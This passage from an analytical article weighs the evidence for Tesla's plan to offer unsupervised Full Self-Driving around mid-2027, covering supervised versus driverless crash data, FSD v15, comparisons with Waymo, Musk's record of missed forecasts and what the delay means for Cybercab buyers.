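Software is ready to drive alone if it makes few enough dangerous mistakes per mile when nobody is watching the road. The usual standard is the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads. Almost all of Tesla's data comes from cars supervised by a human, who prevents some of the failures that a test of readiness should count.

The hypothetical system described earlier makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and its drivers catch 99% of them. Suppose a second system makes one every 100,000 miles, but its drivers have grown used to a smooth ride and catch only 90%. Both crash once per million miles under supervision, so their crash records look the same. Without a driver, the first would crash ten times as often as the second.

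This also makes trends in supervised crashes hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in federal records from January to September 2026 in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was in use and airbags deployed. That is 2.7 times the number a year earlier, while FSD subscriptions grew by 67%. Crashes therefore grew faster than miles driven with the software, unless owners were using it much more. But the share of FSD miles driven in cities also rose, from 36% to 42%, and drivers may have become less attentive, so the software may not have got worse.

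Tesla draws the opposite conclusion from its supervised miles, and advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. It estimates the US average by dividing all the miles Americans drive by the number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one car needed towing. Tesla puts more weight on a comparison with manually driven Teslas, which avoids differences between makes of car. But owners choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so mostly on easier roads. In both comparisons, the FSD figure measures the software and an attentive human together.

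Figures on critical interventions, in which the driver takes over to prevent something dangerous, would be much better evidence. Musk has these figures and refuses to share them, according to Fortune (2025). The public substitute is a tracker where volunteers upload problems from their own drives. Musk has cited it as proof of progress, although the volunteers are few and not a random sample of owners.

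### FSD v15

Tesla is counting on FSD v15 to make unsupervised driving possible in customer cars. The neural network in v14 had about 1 billion parameters, and v15's has about 10 billion, according to 华尔街见闻. Musk wrote in April, in a post quoted by Teslarati, that Tesla had improved its "small model" so quickly that the large one had not caught up, and that v15 would be the large one. A larger network can usually learn to handle more kinds of unusual situations, which matter most when no human is there to help, but nobody can calculate its failure rate from its parameter count.

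Tesla split the work on v15 into seven parallel lines and adds each to the taxis' software when it is ready. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD v15 is a ‘step-change,’ Optimus sells in 2027* reports that Tesla told JPMorgan analysts in August that about 40% of the new technology, or roughly three of the seven lines, was already running in the Austin taxis. The taxis' driverless miles this year therefore come from a series of different builds.

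Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD v15 startet* that the first release in November, version 15.0.1, went only to redesigned Model Ys built since late 2025, in the United States and Canada. Tesla plans a wider release in December. It told JPMorgan that the AI4 computer is good enough for v15 and for unsupervised driving, but is also introducing a revised computer, AI4.5, with about 10% more processing power and twice the memory. If the wider release slows when it reaches cars with the original AI4, their owners will have reason to doubt Tesla's assurance.

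Musk says the taxis run the same version, but Tesla's release notes for owners do not mention autonomous driving, according to *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026). Operational work may partly explain the gap between the software's release and the second quarter of 2027. In 苏's translation of the October call, Elluswamy says customer cars must also connect to Tesla's geofencing and fleet management systems before the first can join Robotaxi.

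In the most specific safety claim about v15, Tesla says its new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a description of the road, makes critical interventions 25 times rarer. Faisal (2026) points out in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that Tesla has not published the rate before or after. Faisal cites an Electrek estimate that v15 would need a critical intervention about once every 50,000 miles, which implies one every 2,000 miles before the improvement.

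Even if that estimate is right, it isn't enough to work out how often v15 would crash without a driver, because not every intervention prevents a crash. If one in ten does, v15 would crash once every 500,000 miles on its own, and if half do, it would crash once every 100,000 miles. An American vehicle is in a police-reported crash roughly once every 300,000 miles, so v15 could be better or worse than an average driver, depending on what fraction of interventions prevent crashes. Only Tesla can estimate that fraction, by replaying interventions in simulation.

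### The 10-billion-mile threshold

In January 2026 Musk said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of data before it could safely release unsupervised driving. The fleet was approaching that total by the April earnings call, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). The fleet has almost certainly passed 10 billion miles since then. Assuming each subscription accounts for 500 miles a month, the fleet adds roughly 800 million miles a month and has now driven about 15 billion.

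Collecting so many miles is useful because they include rare situations. One that arises once in 100 million miles, such as a mattress falling off a lorry in heavy rain, would occur about 100 times in 10 billion. Tesla can use recordings of these events to train the network and to test whether a new version would have handled them correctly. A company with a few hundred taxis might wait years to record a single case.

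The 10-billion-mile threshold measures how much driving Tesla has recorded, which is weak evidence of how well the current software drives. The miles built up over several years and many versions, and v15 contributed almost none of them before November. Some were driven by HW3 cars, which will never drive unsupervised. If a single version had driven 10 billion miles unsupervised, that would be excellent evidence, because its fatal crashes could be compared with the more than 100 that average American drivers would have over the same distance. Supervised miles can't support that comparison.

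Reaching the ten-billion-mile threshold may have been necessary for the release, but it evidently was not enough. The total was nearly there in April, when Musk guessed that the release would come in the fourth quarter, and Tesla still postponed it in October.

### The driverless taxis' record

The Robotaxi fleet is much more relevant evidence, because nobody in its driverless cars is supervising. On the July earnings call, Elluswamy cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million, so the taxis drove about four-fifths of those miles after the call.

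NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including many that a human driver would never report to the police. Motorhead counts 24 reports for Tesla's driverless taxis through September. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One of the crashes in August and September put someone in hospital. Another 19 crashes happened in taxis with a safety monitor aboard.

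At least six of the driverless crashes had therefore happened before Elluswamy spoke in July. He may still have been right that none was "notable", since most seem to have been minor. 华尔街见闻 reports Tesla as claiming that its cars had caused no major accidents, which is a much narrower claim than the English wording suggests.

Tesla's mileage figures suggest that crashes of its driverless cars are growing more slowly than miles, although Motorhead argues that taxi crashes are growing faster. The driverless cars had six crashes by the end of June over at most about 380,000 miles, or at least 16 per million miles. From July to September they had 18 over at least 1.6 million miles, or at most about 11 per million. With so few crashes, the improvement could be luck.

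The Cybercab's own crashes also sound worse in headlines than in detail. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a total of eight for its first two months. The figure comes from federal records, which NHTSA released on 16 November, according to AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 mph, and the two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds during tests with a human driver. Motorhead's count of 24 probably includes some of the four driverless crashes, so the two counts should not be added together.

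In five of the taxi crashes, an employee was steering the car remotely. Three of these have happened since Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the employee took control. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four reports from July, including a Model Y crash that Tesla filed as a remote operator collision, which may be one of the five.

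The SAE standard distinguishes a remote human who advises the system from one who drives the car. A taxi that stops safely by itself and waits for help may well still count as level 4, and Motorhead accepts that remote driving does not disqualify Tesla. But Tesla's software sometimes gets stuck, and the human who takes over remotely can make things worse. A low crash rate in the taxis is therefore partly due to the people supporting them, and Tesla would need many more such people if customers' cars joined the fleet.

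### What 2 million miles can show

Even if the taxis had driven 2 million miles without a crash, their true crash rate could still be above zero, because a fleet with a low rate can be lucky. If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

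For 2 million miles, 3/*n* is 1.5 per million miles, or one per 667,000 miles. A perfect record over that distance would rule out only higher rates. The table compares this rate with approximate national rates for 2023, when Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles.

| Type of crash | US average | Expected in 2 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | One per 530,000 miles | About 4 | 1.6 million |
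| With an injury | One per 1.9 million miles | About 1 | 5.7 million |
| Fatal | One per 86 million miles | 0.02 | 260 million |

These rates count each crash once, but most crashes involve two or more vehicles, so the rate per vehicle is nearly twice as high. A fleet would therefore need proportionally fewer miles to show that it beats the average driver. Even so, the fact that Tesla's taxis have had no fatal crash is almost no evidence that they are safe. A fleet with ten times the national average rate of fatal crashes would still drive 2 million miles without one about four times in five.

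The taxis were in 24 crashes in 2 million miles. That is 12 per million miles, or one every 83,000 miles, though because of chance the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 per million. This is far higher than the police-reported rate for human drivers, but police never hear about most minor crashes. Tesla and Waymo both cite a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. Including these and counting each vehicle involved brings the rate for human drivers to roughly seven per million miles.

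Tesla's rate is still higher than that, but the national average includes a lot of motorway driving, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Motorhead's title says that the taxis have become less safe than humans. That may be true, but 24 mostly minor crashes are not enough evidence to show it.

Injury crashes are a fairer test, because they are harder to miss and matter more. If the crash that put someone in hospital was the only one with an injury, Tesla's driverless taxis have had one injury crash in nearly 2 million miles. Human drivers would have had about four over that distance at the rate Waymo uses for Phoenix, which is the lowest rate among its five cities. At that rate, they would have had one or none by chance about one time in ten. This is mildly encouraging for Tesla, though one more injury crash would make the evidence much weaker.

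Tesla will have more evidence by the date it has set. A question about Robotaxi's revenue on the October call assumed growth of 15% a week. If driverless mileage kept growing at that rate, the total would reach 260 million miles around the start of June 2027. Tesla might then have enough data to draw some conclusions about fatal crashes, just as customer cars were due to start driving unsupervised. At 5% a week, which would still be fast, the total would be only about 14 million miles by the end of June.

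Tesla kept changing the software as the driverless miles accumulated, but all of these calculations treat those miles as if a single version had driven them. The record up to September is therefore mainly evidence about the builds before v15. It also comes from streets and hours that Tesla chose.

### How Waymo's record compares

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, more than 130 times Tesla's total at the end of September. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. In Austin, where both companies operate, Waymo had driven 21 million miles with 0.52 injury crashes per million, compared with 3.25 for human drivers.

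| | Waymo | Tesla's driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver | 271.3 million to June 2026 | Nearly 2 million to September 2026 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | About 0.5, if there was only one |
| Hours | Round the clock in San Francisco and some other cities | 6 am to 10 pm, as of September |
| Remote employee driving at the time of a crash | None in its crash reports | Three crashes |
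| Published comparison with human drivers | By city and type of crash | None for driverless miles |

Tesla's and Waymo's injury rates are close, but Waymo's is based on roughly 180 crashes and Tesla's on only one. A single crash is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 2.8 per million miles, so Tesla's taxis could be as safe as Waymo's or several times more dangerous.

Total crash reports do not show a clear difference between Tesla and Waymo either. Motorhead says that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have filed more than 2,700 since 2021. Dividing that total by Waymo's driverless miles gives about ten reports per million miles, compared with Tesla's 12. This rate is rough because it includes Zoox's crashes and crashes with test drivers, but it suggests that frequent small bumps are normal for robotaxis. In Waymo's data, 41% of collisions changed the speed of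 the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

The driving conditions favour Tesla. Its taxis stop at 10 pm, before the hours when drunk drivers are most common, and Lambert reports that they avoid the harder parts of town. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers exclude motorways and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These benchmarks are several times higher than the national injury rate, partly because of those choices and partly because Waymo counts vehicles and allows for unreported injuries. Tesla's taxis mostly stay off motorways too, but a benchmark for their quieter streets would probably be lower than Waymo's.

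Waymo has an obvious interest in the result of its own analysis, but it lists the federal reports it used so that other researchers can repeat the work. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found an advantage, though a smaller one. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

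The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception in that study. This is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figure of 84% fewer injury crashes in the city, unless the two analyses counted different kinds of crash or covered different periods. Tesla also began in Austin, where even Waymo, with its long record elsewhere, can apparently look less good.

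Waymo's results show that a driverless service can be much safer than human drivers, but not that Tesla's is. Waymo uses lidar and detailed maps as well as cameras, and its engineers have spent years on a service that operates only in areas the company has prepared for.

### A gradual release with private data

Tesla's best argument is that it plans to release the software gradually. In April Musk said customers would get unsupervised driving "as we feel like a particular geography is confirmed to be safe". He cited complex junctions, bad road markings and weather as reasons for going slowly. A company can learn how its cars drive alone only by letting some of them do so, and starting with a small fleet limits how many people they can hurt while it learns.

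It is harder to see how Tesla would confirm that the software is safe in each new place. If its taxis drove 100,000 miles in a new city without a crash, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only crash rates above one per 33,000 miles, which is too weak a limit to show that the software is safe there. Tesla would also have to rely on its record in other cities, on simulation, and on interventions by local owners using FSD (Supervised). That could be a sound method, but outsiders cannot check the simulation results or the intervention data.

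Musk also said it made no sense to release unsupervised driving at large scale while Tesla knew of major improvements that would make it safer. Electrek objected that software always has improvements on the way, so this standard would delay the release forever. The objection holds for small improvements, but if Tesla really expected v15 to make critical interventions 25 times rarer, waiting a few months for it was sensible. The objection will be stronger if Tesla gives the same reason again in 2027.

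Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which presents evidence for European approval of the supervised product, lists more than 230,000 tests in six cities, each an encounter with a feature such as a traffic light or roundabout. It reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. By the same 3/*n* rule, those tests rule out a rate above one safety-critical event per 77,000 encounters. A car that met five such features per mile would meet 77,000 in about 15,000 miles, a little over a year of ordinary driving. The tests support supervised use but fall well short of the evidence needed for unsupervised driving.

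Critics complain that Tesla has driven too few driverless miles and withholds the rest of its data. More driving will address the first complaint, but Tesla would have to release the data to address the second. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, was reportedly on. They found the crashes in federal records with redactions that limit what the public can learn. Lambert (2026) had raised the same complaint in September in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

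Those deaths do not show that FSD is more dangerous than human drivers, who would also have fatal crashes over billions of miles. But without descriptions of the crashes, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the software made a mistake or whether the driver had time to correct it. Those details matter most in judging whether a car can drive without supervision. Tesla may have commercial reasons for secrecy, but Waymo also has competitors and publishes far more.

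The second complaint will become more important once v15 reaches most subscribers. At 800 million supervised miles a month and one critical intervention every 50,000 miles, Tesla would record about 16,000 interventions a month. Well before the second quarter of 2027, it should have plenty of data to estimate how often v15 would fail without supervision on different kinds of road. Unless Tesla publishes the results, owners deciding whether to trust the software will have to rely mainly on crash reports from a small taxi fleet.

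## How the 2027 target compares with Tesla's earlier dates

Every year since 2016, Musk has forecast that Teslas would drive themselves within about two years, but he has variously meant a demonstration drive, a taxi service, or unsupervised driving in customer cars. A demonstration drive needs one car to complete one route, which engineers can rehearse. A taxi service needs a fleet that works every day. Unsupervised driving in customer cars is harder still because Tesla has less control over the cars.

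| When and where | Promise | For when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016, call with reporters | Demonstration: a Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | Did not happen |
| Apr 2017, TED talk | Customer cars: the driver can sleep at the wheel | About 2019 | Did not happen |
| Feb 2018, earnings call | Demonstration: the same coast-to-coast drive | August 2018 at the latest | Did not happen |
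| Nov 2018, podcast interview | Customer cars: full self-driving as a general solution | 2019 | Did not happen |
| Apr 2019, investor event | Taxi service: more than a million robotaxis, largely owners' cars | 2020 | Service opened in 2025 with about a dozen cars, all Tesla's own |
| Jul 2020, Shanghai conference | Customer cars: the basic functions of level 5 | End of 2020 | Did not happen |
| Jan 2021, earnings call | Customer cars: more reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | Owners still had to supervise |
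| Jul 2023, Shanghai conference | Customer cars: level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Did not happen |
| Oct 2024, Cybercab unveiling | Unsupervised FSD starts in Texas and California | 2025 | Taxis only, with staff aboard until about the end of the year in Texas and to this day in California |
| Oct 2024, Cybercab unveiling | Taxi service: Cybercab in production | 2026 | Slow production from April 2026, paid rides from September |
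| Jan 2025, earnings call | Taxi service: paid unsupervised rides in Austin | June 2025 | Opened on time, with a monitor in every car |
| Apr 2025, earnings call | Customer cars: owners can sleep on the way in many US cities | End of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Apr 2025, earnings call | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | Second half of 2026 | Not close by early December |
| Jun 2025, post on X | Demonstration: a new car drives itself from the factory to its buyer | 28 June 2025 | Happened on time |
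| Jul 2025, earnings call | Customer cars: unsupervised personal use in several US cities | End of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Jul 2025, earnings call | Taxi service: available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin and the Bay Area only |
| Jul 2025, earnings call | Customer cars: owners can add them to Tesla's fleet | 2026 | Now due around the second quarter of 2027 |
| Oct 2025, earnings call | Taxi service: no safety drivers in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | Tesla began removing monitors from public rides on 22 January 2026, in some cars |
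| Jan 2026, earnings call | Taxi service: driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Two states by early December |
| Apr 2026, earnings call | Customer cars: gradual release of unsupervised FSD | "Probably" the fourth quarter of 2026 | Tesla postponed it in October |
| Jul 2026, earnings call | Taxi service: driverless mileage keeps growing by more than 10% a week | Rest of 2026 | On track in October |
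| Oct 2026, earnings call | Customer cars: unsupervised FSD, starting in Tesla's taxi fleet | Around the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

### Demonstration drives

Musk said the coast-to-coast drive would take a car from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square, where it would drop off its passengers and park itself. The car would also charge without human help. In February 2018 he said the drive was three months away, or six "at the outside", but Tesla has never shown one.

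Tesla kept a smaller promise in June 2025, when a new Model Y drove about 15 miles from the Austin factory to its buyer's home with nobody aboard. Tesla then put the car back on FSD (Supervised), so its new owner had to watch the road. A month later, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) for the July 2025 call, Musk said that by the end of that year new cars around Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area would deliver themselves by default. Tesla still has no California permit for driverless cars, so the Bay Area part of that prediction cannot have come true.

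### Taxi services

The million robotaxis that Tesla predicted in April 2019 were mostly going to be cars that people already owned, which would join its network after a software update. The service that opened six years later had roughly a dozen cars. They covered 7,000 miles in their first 31 days, according to Fortune (2025), or less than 20 miles per car per day.

Tesla had more trouble removing the monitors than opening the service. Quartz's *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost* reported that in October 2025 Musk expected large parts of Austin to have no safety drivers by the end of the year, and the service to reach eight to ten metropolitan areas. On the July 2026 call, according to AllMind's transcript, Elluswamy said the first fully unsupervised taxis in Austin started "around the end of last year". Public rides without a monitor followed about three weeks into January 2026.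 This was a short delay for Tesla, though only some of the cars were driverless. The expansion fell further behind schedule, with only seven areas open by July 2026.

Musk's forecast for the Cybercab was more accurate. In October 2024 he predicted production in 2026, while admitting that he tends to be optimistic about dates, and on the April 2026 call he said production had just begun. Paid rides started that September. He kept the promise on a reduced scale, since Tesla had built only a few hundred Cybercabs by late October.

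Elon Musk's forecasts for the size of Tesla's driverless taxi service shrank during 2026. In January he expected it to cover between a quarter and half of the United States by the end of the year, and in April he hoped for a dozen states. By early December Tesla had driverless taxis in Texas and Florida, so it would have to open in ten more states within four weeks to match even the April figure.

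### Unsupervised driving in customer cars

Tesla has missed every date so far for unsupervised driving in customer cars and has not launched even a reduced version. Its taxis differ mainly in that they do carry passengers, though they arrived late and in small numbers.

Tesla has come closer to meeting its dates for supervised software. Hetzner (2021) reported in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month* that every US buyer of FSD would be able to request the test version by the end of September 2021. Tesla then gave access only to drivers with high safety scores, and did not open the software to all North American buyers until November 2022. But the driver remained liable for any crash, so even an on-time release of this kind would be weak evidence of when Tesla will let owners stop watching the road.

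In 2024, Tesla made one of its few forecasts with a measurable safety standard. Its goal was 600,000 miles between critical interventions by the second quarter of 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla gives update on self-driving roadmap, v13 slips, more promises*. Nearly a year and a half after that deadline, Electrek's rough estimate for v15 is about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, a twelfth of the goal.

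Dow writes that Tesla's standard answer for a decade has been "end of next year", and that "middle of next year" is a change. The change is smaller than it sounds, because since 2019 Musk has more often named the end of the current year than the end of the next. The table's forecasts of that kind for customer cars were made five to eleven months before the target date, and the target Tesla gave in October was about seven months away.

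### The April guess and the October slip

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 April 2026, Musk answered a shareholder's question about when unsupervised Full Self-Driving would reach customers' cars: "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter" (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Electrek reported this as the fourth quarter "at the earliest", which is harsher than what Musk said, because he gave the fourth quarter as his best guess and the release could have come before or after it.

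The guess did not depend on v15. On the same call, Musk described v14.3, the version Tesla was then releasing, as the last piece of the puzzle for unsupervised FSD. He described v15 as a further margin of safety, but in October Elluswamy tied unsupervised driving in customer cars to it. The first owners received v15 in November, within the range Musk had given, while Tesla's forecast for unsupervised driving moved back by half a year. Part of the delay probably comes from validating v15 and preparing to manage customers' cars, rather than from getting a first release out.

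Tesla gave no sign of the delay in its prepared remarks in July. Musk talked about scaling Robotaxi without hurting anyone, and Elluswamy described the service at length, but neither gave a date for customer cars.

If the middle of each quarter stands for the whole quarter, the target moved back 181 days, from 16 November 2026 to 16 May 2027. This happened over the 182 days between 22 April and 21 October, so the target slipped by about one day for each day that passed. Owners had 208 days left to wait in April and 207 in October.

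A ratio of 0 means the date has held. Between 0 and 1, the date slips more slowly than time passes, so the launch still gets closer. At 1 the wait stays the same length, and above 1 it grows. If the ratio stayed at a value *r* below 1, each day that passed would shorten the wait by 1 − *r* days, so a forecast wait of *T* days would last *T*/(1 − *r*) days.

This formula is a poor way to predict the launch because the result is very sensitive to *r*. Starting from 207 days in October 2026, an *r* of 0.5 gives a launch in December 2027, 0.9 gives June 2032, and 1 gives no launch. Tesla's two answers are too vague to show which value is right. If Musk meant the last day of the fourth quarter and Elluswamy meant the first day of the second, the slip was 91 days and *r* was 0.5. If Musk meant the first day of the fourth quarter and Elluswamy meant the last day of the second, the slip was 272 days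 and *r* was about 1.5.

Even with exact dates, two answers would give only one slip, which isn't enough to tell whether there will be another. Tesla may have found a single problem that takes six months to fix, so the new date could hold. Or it may keep naming a date about seven months ahead because that is soon enough to please shareholders but distant enough to be safe. Both explanations fit a ratio of 1.

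In July 2025, Musk was confident that owners in several cities would have unsupervised driving by the end of that year. His forecast provides a third point of comparison, though it was not for quite the same product. In the 455 days between that forecast and October 2026, the target moved back 501 days, or about 1.1 days for each day that passed. The 2026 delay was therefore not the first of its size, so a single problem is less likely to explain it.

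Tesla's next earnings call, probably in late January 2027, should provide another data point. If Tesla keeps its second-quarter target, the ratio since October will be 0. The ratio would be 1 if the target moved to about late August.

### Does the record make a new date worthless?

In April, Electrek described a cycle in which Musk makes a grand claim, the deadline passes, and he then explains that the problem is harder than he thought. According to The Driven, observers counted 2026 as the tenth year in a row with such a promise. That count may be one year short, because Musk predicted in June 2016 that complete autonomy would arrive within two years.

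A reader could turn such a record into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for forecasting from a run of identical trials. After *n* failures and no successes, it estimates the chance of success next time as 1/(*n* + 2). Eleven years of forecasts without a success would give the next one a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8%.

The rule assumes that every year is a separate trial with the same unknown chance of success, which is plainly untrue here. Musk missed most of these dates because the software could not drive safely without a human, so the eleven misses are closer to one long failure than to eleven independent ones. The software has also improved. At the end of 2025, the rule would have given similarly poor odds for driverless taxis, but Tesla started removing the monitors three weeks later.

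It is more careful to call Tesla's dates uninformative than to say they are always wrong. For the dates to be uninformative, Tesla would have to forecast about the same wait whatever state its software was in, and there is some evidence that it does. The waits Musk forecast stayed within the same range of months from 2020 to 2025, while the software changed greatly. Electrek also points out that v15 is at least the third version in a row that Tesla has presented as the decisive one.

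In 2023, investors sued Tesla, alleging that Musk had misled them about when its cars would drive themselves. Tesla's lawyers replied that his statements were "corporate puffery", the legal term for optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A federal judge accepted this argument and dismissed the case in September 2024, but left the investors free to try again. Owners have little reason to rely on the 2027 date more than Tesla's lawyers thought investors should rely on the earlier ones.

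But if Tesla's dates really are uninformative, Musk's habit of saying "next year" is not evidence against a launch in 2027 either. A reader who ignores those dates still has to estimate the launch date from other evidence, such as the taxis' crash record.

The argument also doesn't fit the taxis well. When Tesla has given a date a few months away for something it would run itself, something has usually happened close to that date. This was true of the Austin launch, the start of Cybercab production and the car that delivered itself, and nearly true of the removal of the monitors. Musk was much less accurate about scale, as when he predicted that Robotaxi would reach half of the US population in 2025. Tesla's near-term dates therefore seem to be some guide to whether a launch will happen, but very little guide to how many people will be able to use it.

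### Is this date different?

The 2027 date may be more credible than the earlier ones because Tesla now runs driverless cars, its promise is narrower, and an engineer gave the date.

Tesla now runs driverless taxis, which it did not do when Musk made most of his earlier forecasts. From 2016 to 2024, no Tesla carried the public without a human responsible for watching the road. But the taxis support the new date only if their performance carries over to customer cars, and the problems Musk described in April give some reason for doubt. He said the main limits on expansion were matters of convenience rather than safety. Some cars got stuck at ambiguous traffic signals, and others repeatedly circled the block trying to turn into a closed road. Such problems would be harder to manage across thousands of customers' cars.

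Tesla already had driverless taxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston in April, when Musk guessed that customers' cars would get unsupervised driving in the fourth quarter of 2026. Six months later, Tesla delayed that date. The October date deserves more faith only if something important has changed since April. The obvious candidates are the arrival of v15 and a taxi fleet that has driven several times as many miles, but neither guarantees that customers' cars will be ready by summer 2027.

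The narrower scope is a better reason to trust the 2027 target, because Tesla is more likely to launch fleet use on time than go-anywhere driving. Yet Tesla has missed its dates for fleet use too. In July 2025, Musk said owners would be able to add their cars to the fleet "confidently next year", meaning 2026. The 2019 plan for a million robotaxis was much the same idea, and compared with that plan, a launch in mid-May 2027 would be more than six years late. The April promise was also narrower than the one from 2016, because Musk had already limited it to a gradual release, one place at a time.

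The fact that an engineer named the date adds weight only if Elluswamy forecasts better than Musk and was giving his own estimate rather than one the company had agreed on. His record is short and mixed. On the July 2025 call, just after Musk had promised unsupervised driving for owners by the end of that year, Elluswamy noted that customers' cars had the same hardware as the taxis and added, "it's just a software update". He gave no date of his own, but he didn't qualify Musk's. By October 2026, he was describing a fleet that Tesla would have to manage.

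Elluswamy's forecasts in July 2026 have been more accurate so far. He expected driverless mileage to keep growing at a double-digit weekly rate for the rest of the year, and the total rose fast enough to match, from 380,000 miles at the time of that call to more than 3.3 million in October. He also expected the time needed to launch in a new city to keep falling towards zero, but Tesla had expanded only from six driverless cities to eight by December. His forecasts seem to be a reasonable guide to how quickly an existing fleet will grow. Expansion into new places, which is closer to what customer cars require, has been slower than he suggested.

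Of the three reasons, only the narrower scope makes Tesla much more likely to meet the date, because the company is promising less. If Tesla repeats what it did with its taxis, a few owners' cars will join the fleet in one or two cities around the middle of 2027, and Tesla will say it has met its target. Nothing in its record since 2016 suggests that most owners will be able to stop watching the road by then.

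## What the delay means for Cybercab buyers

Tesla began taking private orders for the Cybercab on 13 November 2026, about six months before its forecast date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. Model Y owners can drive their cars themselves while they wait for that software, but Cybercab owners cannot. If the 2027 date also applied to the Cybercab, Tesla would be selling a car that buyers could not use until the software arrived.

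### The "useless car" argument

Dow raised this objection on the afternoon of the October call, asking what buyers would do with "a vehicle with no steering wheel and no self-driving software". In steps, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can drive a Cybercab by hand.
2. A Cybercab can therefore carry its owner only if its software drives without supervision.
3. Customers' cars will not get unsupervised software until around the second quarter of 2027.
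4. A Cybercab that Tesla has sold to a customer is a customer's car.
5. So a Cybercab delivered in December 2026 will be useless to its owner until at least the spring of 2027.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and another missed date would make the wait longer.

Electrek (2026) reported in August that Tesla's remote operators monitor the cars and can take over in an emergency. The software therefore has to recognise trouble and stop safely, but it does not have to solve every problem alone. The article's claim that no version of the car works unless it can drive with no human able to intervene slightly overstates the requirement.

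The weakest step is assuming that Tesla's date for customers' cars also applies to the Cybercab. Dow had reason to assume this because Dow understood both dates as parts of one answer, but Tesla's executives were probably answering two separate questions. Potter made much the same assumption the next morning, writing that full autonomy still depended on software Tesla had not shipped.

### Does the 2027 date cover the Cybercab?

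Cybercabs have carried paying passengers in Austin since September. By mid-November, the volunteer-run Robotaxi Tracker counted 278 of them in operation, about 40% of Tesla's taxi fleet, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). Tesla therefore has software that can drive a Cybercab around part of Austin, and it will drive a privately owned Cybercab the same way.

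A customer's Model Y is harder to run without supervision in large part because the owner usually decides how it is maintained and where it goes. Tesla controls both for the Cybercab. Its subscription includes routine maintenance, tyres and windscreens, and the car may operate only in areas that Tesla has approved. A private Cybercab would therefore operate much like one of Tesla's own taxis. That may be why Tesla was willing to sell it before offering unsupervised driving to Model Y owners, though Tesla has not given this as its reason.

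Elluswamy's forecast could refer only to the first step he described, in which owners add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet. TechSpot treats the second quarter of 2027 as a possible date for that step. If he meant only that, the delay stops a Cybercab buyer from earning money with the car but not from riding in it.

Dow's argument is therefore probably wrong, though no private owner has yet shown this. On 3 December the software for personal use was still unfinished, and Musk said it was a week or two from release. If Tesla delivered a car before releasing that software, Dow would be right until the release.

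In July Electrek set a higher standard, arguing that the Cybercab would become useful only when it could run unsupervised at scale and outside small service areas. The same article said Tesla would not sell the car to consumers in the foreseeable future, but Tesla opened orders four months later. Even so, the higher standard is fair for a private buyer, who has already spent $29,990 on the car, while a taxi passenger who needs to go beyond the service area loses little by taking a different one.

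Tesla's latest claims about its taxis should reassure buyers only a little. Tesla said at its annual meeting on 3 December that the fleet had covered more than 10 million autonomous miles, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The fleet had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October, and growth of 15% a week would have brought that to only about 8 million by the meeting. Either growth was faster, or the new figure includes miles with an employee aboard. Musk also said he knew of "zero injuries", which is hard to reconcile with the driverless taxi crash in August or September that put someone in hospital.

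### From fleet buyers to private buyers

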